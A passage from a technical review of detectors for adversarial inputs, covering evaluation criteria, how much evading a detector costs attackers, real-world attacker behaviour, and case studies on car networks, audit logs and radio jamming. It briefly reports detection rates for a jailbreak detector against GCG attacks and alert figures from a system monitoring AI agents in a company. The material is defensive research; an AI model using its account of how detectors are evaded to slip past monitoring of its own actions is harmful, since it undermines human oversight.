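- **The attack takes the whole detector into account.** The testers should try as hard to defeat their detector as a real attacker would.
- **The results include the detection rate at a fixed, low false positive rate.** Carlini and colleagues ask for a full ROC curve from any defence that rejects inputs.
- **The attack comes in several strengths.** Larger changes should succeed more often, and very large ones should always succeed. If they don't, the attack itself is probably faulty.
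- **The code is public.** Researchers who re-examined a group of defences in 2018 spent five times as long rebuilding them as testing them.

| Study | Attack on the detector | Low false positive rate | Several strengths | Public code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAARD | White-box | For fixed attacks only | Yes | Yes |
| MeetSafe | White-box, apparently weak | No, up to about 10% | No | None linked |
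| Feldsar and colleagues | Grey-box | Roughly, 2.5% to 7.3% | No | None linked |
| Vashagh and Razavi-Far | White-box | Yes, 1% and 5% | No | Yes |
| Borji | White-box, and without the fitted values | Yes, 5% | No | Yes |

No study meets all four conditions. This matters less for Borji's study, because one successful attack is enough to show that a detector can fail, while a claim of resistance covers attacks nobody has tried. Among the defenders' own tests, Vashagh and Razavi-Far's is the most informative, and in most cases more than half of the attacks get through. Carlini and colleagues warn that an ineffective defence could still satisfy every item on their longer checklist.

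### Raising the attacker's cost

A detector that attackers can evade may still be useful if it makes attacks harder. Feldsar and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. Without a detector, their attack on MNIST needed an average of 51 queries, each of which checks one candidate image. With a detector, it needed between 425 and 10,000, depending on the rule. On CIFAR-10, the number rose from 174 to between 439 and 2,568. The changes to the images also had to be 11% to 18% larger on MNIST and 3% to 9% larger on CIFAR-10.

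Attacking the low-confidence rule on MNIST took 10,000 queries per image, and the rule still caught 89% of the resulting images, so an attacker would need about 92,000 queries for each undetected image.

But in this setting the attacker runs those queries on private copies, where the defender can't see or limit them. Vashagh and Razavi-Far measured 0.36 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image for their classifier and verifier together. At that speed, 92,000 queries take about half a minute. Other models may be slower, but the computing time would deter few motivated attackers. In Borji's experiment, evading the detector didn't require a larger change to the input or lower the attack's success rate, although Borji didn't report the extra computing time.

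The argument is stronger if the attacker has no copy of the system and must experiment on the live one, where every failure can raise an alarm. The verifier missed 57% of the informed attacks on CIFAR-10. At that rate, if attempts are independent, an attacker who needs to evade it ten times in a row has a 0.4% chance. This protects the system only if someone responds to the first alarm, and none of these studies tested an attacker under these conditions.

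## Evidence from real recordings, alarm rates and running time

The detectors described so far have almost no published record in live use. A live deployment would show how often a detector raises false alarms on ordinary inputs and whether it catches real attackers who try to evade it. The nearest substitute is traffic recorded from a real system with simulated attacks added. These recordings can give a realistic false positive rate for the place and period they cover, but the detection rate depends on which attacks the researchers simulated. In laboratory data, researchers stage the normal inputs as well as the attacks.

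### What real attackers do

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, a collection of reports about AI failures, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples. This is weak evidence, because a successful evasion may go unnoticed. They also obtained data from a security company that uses a deep-learning model to detect phishing pages. In July 2022, the model was uncertain about roughly 9,000 pages, which experts had to check by hand. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training set. In a small sample of the rest, the attackers had used tricks known for decades.

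*Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) uses 100 phishing pages that got past a commercial detector, some of them with a blurry logo or a strange background pattern. The finding is encouraging for anomaly scores, which look for unusual inputs like these. But the sample left out every page that the model had confidently misjudged, and the study doesn't show how many harmless pages were just as unusual. Also, only the attackers could confirm whether they meant the blurry logos and strange patterns to fool the model.

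Real attackers seem to make little use of the gradient calculations behind most research attacks. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) know of very few cases where these calculations were used to cause harm on a production system. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that they are impractical against network intrusion detection because outsiders can't see the model's parameters or query it, and because the features of network traffic constrain one another. Simple changes made without access to the model are more practical.

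Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The first- and third-place teams needed 320 and 608 queries and relied only on their knowledge of the field. A detector that fails against a fully informed attacker may therefore still be useful against the attackers likely to target it. Tests with gradient attacks don't measure that usefulness.

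### Maverick on traffic from two cars

The control units in a car exchange messages over a shared network called CAN. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani tested their detector, Maverick, on messages recorded in a 2019 Ford and a 2021 Genesis G80. An ensemble of 254 decision trees classifies each message as harmless or as an attack, and Maverick looks for messages altered so that the trees misclassify them. For these tests, a program made the alterations to the recorded messages.

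The OC-score compares a new list of leaves with every stored one. Maverick replaces this search with an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its input. Because the autoencoder trains only on the reference set, it should reproduce familiar lists well and unusual ones badly. The anomaly score is

score = (1/√n) · Σ min(|uᵢ − vᵢ|, 1)

Here u is the new list, v is the autoencoder's reproduction and n is the number of trees. Suppose three trees give the list (3, 7, 2) and the autoencoder reproduces it as (3.1, 7.0, 5.6). The capped differences are 0.1, 0 and 1, so the score is 1.1/√3, or 0.64. The cap makes sense because leaf numbers are only labels.

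| Car | OC-score, time per message | Maverick, time per message | Attacks Maverick caught | Maverick's false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | 6,299 µs | 74 µs | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Genesis | 31,539 µs | 56 µs | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The OC-score detected attacks about equally well. In the worst of the five repetitions on the Genesis data, Maverick caught 99.8% of attacks and had 0.3% false positives.

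The time limit is 112 microseconds (µs) per message. An average CAN message has 112 bits, and the faster version of the standard network carries a million bits per second, which allows 8,929 messages a second. The newer network in the Genesis carries longer messages at a higher speed, so the limit is the same. At the speeds in the table, the OC-score could check only about 159 messages a second from the Ford and 32 from the Genesis.

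Maverick met the time limit when Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani ran it on a PC, but a car's processor that was 1.6 times slower would miss it on the Ford data. Training the autoencoder took between 21 and 199 minutes, although this happens before the detector is in use.

### Why the exact search took so long

These OC-score timings are longer than those in the original tests, at least partly because the ensembles are larger. Devos and colleagues gave each leaf a one-byte code, which let the processor compare a new input with 32 stored examples at once. One byte can distinguish 256 leaves, but a tree ten tests deep, the maximum in the car experiments, can have 1,024. Such trees may need two-byte codes, which halve the number of examples compared at once.

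Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani had already used the two-byte version with the entire reference set in *Fast Evasion Detection & Alert Management in Tree-Ensemble-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*. If they did so again for Maverick, each stored example took up 508 bytes, compared with 20 to 100 bytes in the 2022 tests by Devos and colleagues, which used 20 to 100 trees. The processor would then have had 5 to 25 times as much data to read per example.

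A smaller reference set would reduce the running time, but probably not enough to meet the limit. If time falls in proportion to size, keeping 10% of the examples would cut the time to compute the OC-score to about 630 µs on the Ford data and 3,150 µs on the Genesis data. Meeting the limit would require keeping only 1.8% of the Ford examples and 0.4% of the Genesis examples. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani first tried approximate nearest-neighbour searches, but these produced too many false positives.

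### What the equivalence proof leaves open

Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani describe Maverick as mathematically equivalent to the OC-score. For two lists of whole numbers, the formula above gives the number of differing trees divided by √n, so it ranks pairs of lists in the same order as the OC-score's distance. But Maverick compares a new list with the autoencoder's reproduction, which may not match any stored list. The proof doesn't show that this comparison gives the same order as a search for the nearest stored list, so the finding that the two methods detect attacks about equally well comes from experiments, not from the proof.

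The proof also assumes that every normal input lies closer to the reference set than every adversarial example does. If that were true, the OC-score would have an AUC of 1.0 on every data set, but in Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani's own earlier test, it had an AUC of 0.38 on the same Ford data set with a smaller ensemble. Devos and colleagues proved only that, under certain assumptions, inputs with unlikely configurations have higher scores on average.

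### MirGuard on system records

In *MirGuard*, Sang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for intruders in audit records, which log events such as a program opening a file or contacting another computer. Their main data come from exercises run by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which a hired team attacked computers. The records and intrusions are real in a sense, but all the activity was staged. Sang and colleagues simulated attempts to hide the intrusions, for example by adding connections between malicious programs and harmless ones.

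MirGuard turns the records into a graph and trains a neural network to give similar features to slightly altered versions of the same graph. It then groups the features of normal records into clusters and stores only the centres. The anomaly score is the distance to the nearest centre, divided by the average such distance in the training data. Like Maverick, MirGuard avoids searching a large reference set.

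On Cadets, one of the DARPA data sets, this score was slightly more accurate than LOF and took about the same time. Sang and colleagues show this comparison only in a chart. An isolation forest and a one-class support vector machine were slower and only moderately accurate.

The features made a larger difference than the score. Sang and colleagues kept a nearest-neighbour score and replaced MirGuard's network with three others. Without manipulation, F1 was 0.99 with MirGuard's network and 0.91 to 0.94 with the others. With 20% of the graph manipulated, F1 fell to 0.96 with MirGuard's network and to between 0.64 and 0.84 with the others.

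The next table shows the results when the simulated attacker added connections. MAGIC, a rival system, scores records by their nearest neighbours, but its features also differ from MirGuard's.

| Share manipulated | MirGuard, AUC | MirGuard, precision | MAGIC, AUC | MAGIC, precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.999 | 98% | 0.997 | 94% |
| 10% | 0.996 | 98% | 0.921 | 73% |
| 20% | 0.984 | 96% | 0.862 | 64% |
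| 50% | 0.972 | 86% | 0.745 | 33% |

MirGuard performed well against these manipulations, though none was designed specifically to defeat it. It also scored the test data faster than MAGIC (437 seconds against 1,037).

### Radio jamming in a laboratory

*CITADEL* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors of radio jamming, which can cut off wireless sensors in a factory. The researchers took real radio measurements, but in a laboratory, with five sensors and a transmitter they controlled. The detectors had to recognise 15 kinds of jamming absent from the training data.

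CITADEL caught 97.1% of the new attacks with a false positive rate of 0.4%, while a nearest-neighbour score caught 50% with a false positive rate of 20.8%. The nearest-neighbour score used a classifier with two classes instead of CITADEL's four, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the score. CITADEL averages three scores. Used alone, Mahalanobis distance caught 57% of the attacks, an energy score based on the logits caught 8%, and the third score caught 94%. This third score measures how much the classifier's answer changes when the input is reconstructed by a model trained on familiar data.

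CITADEL takes 14.2 milliseconds for a full check, which is fast enough here because each sensor delivers a new measurement only every 250 milliseconds. It would be far too slow for the cars' networks. The thresholds are specific to the site, and Bouferroum and colleagues expect each new factory to need its own calibration.

### How many alarms are real

Attacks are rare in most systems, so even a small false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. If b is the share of inputs that are manipulated, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then

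share of alarms that are real = b·d / (b·d + (1 − b)·f)

Suppose 1 input in 10,000 is manipulated, and the detector catches 99% of manipulated inputs but also flags 1% of normal ones. In a million inputs, it catches 99 of the 100 manipulated ones and flags 9,999 of the 999,900 normal ones, so only about 1 alarm in 100 is real.

| False positive rate | False alarms per million inputs | Share of alarms that are real |
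|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 91% |

Catching every attack instead of 99% would hardly change these shares. A stricter threshold raises them more but also misses more attacks. The neighbour-rank detector for jailbreaks caught 74% of GCG attacks at a false positive rate of 1%, but only 19% at a rate of 0.1%. If 1 prompt in 10,000 were a GCG attack, the stricter setting would raise the share of alarms that are real from 0.7% to only 1.9%.

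Tests usually contain far more attacks than this. Half of the inputs in Maverick's main test were manipulated. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani also varied the share of manipulated inputs from 0% to 10% and found that detection performance stayed consistent. This is expected for the detection rate and the false positive rate, which don't depend on that share, but the fraction of alarms that are real does depend on it.

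In MirGuard's Cadets data, about 1 entry in 127 was malicious. Sang and colleagues report a false positive rate below 0.01% on these data, but this is hard to reconcile with the 98% precision they also report. If the test included all 12,846 malicious entries, that precision implies about 260 false alarms among at most 1.6 million normal entries, a false positive rate of at least 0.016%. At a rate of 0.016%, about 38% of alarms would be real if 1 entry in 10,000 were malicious.

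The number of false alarms depends as much on the number of inputs as on the false positive rate. At 8,929 messages a second, a rate of 0.1% gives about 9 false alarms a second, or 32,000 in an hour's drive. The 0.0% on the Ford data is rounded, and a true rate of 0.04% would still give between three and four a second. To have only one false alarm in 24 hours of driving, the rate would have to be about 1 in 770 million. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take about 2.3 billion normal messages with no false alarms. A real network carries fewer messages than its maximum, but still enough for false alarms to be a problem.

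An operator could require several suspicious messages before raising an alarm. With a false positive rate of 0.1% and independent errors, a block of 100 messages would contain five or more false positives only about once every two days. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since one unusual driving situation can produce many similar messages. The rule would also miss an attack that needs only a few messages. The Maverick study didn't test such a rule.

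At CITADEL's false positive rate of 0.4%, each sensor would raise nearly 60 false alarms an hour. Consecutive measurement windows overlap, so many of these alarms would occur in succession, leaving fewer separate incidents to check.

### Alarm rates in use

The acceptable false positive rate depends on how many inputs someone has to check. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a detector of malicious software packages for two settings, with a false positive rate of 0.1% for PyPI, the public collection of Python software, and 10% for a company. The higher rate can be acceptable when there are fewer packages to check, since 10% of 50 packages and 0.1% of 5,000 both come to five alarms.

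The actual false-positive rate can also differ from the one the operator chose. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that thresholds set for 10% false positives using training data gave 19.4% on new normal data, while thresholds set on held-out data gave 10.0%. When 1% of the inputs were outliers and arrived in bursts, letting the detector update itself from its own unchecked decisions made detection worse in all 96 settings tested, by up to 0.41 in AUC.

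*ADR* (2026) reports alarm figures from a live deployment of a different kind of detector, one that monitors AI agents inside a company. Of the alerts that reached human analysts, 49% were false positives, many caused by harmless but complex work on large codebases. Another 34% were real problems, most often exposed passwords or other credentials. In the remaining 17%, the detector correctly flagged suspicious activity, but most of it came from the company's own security staff testing its defences.
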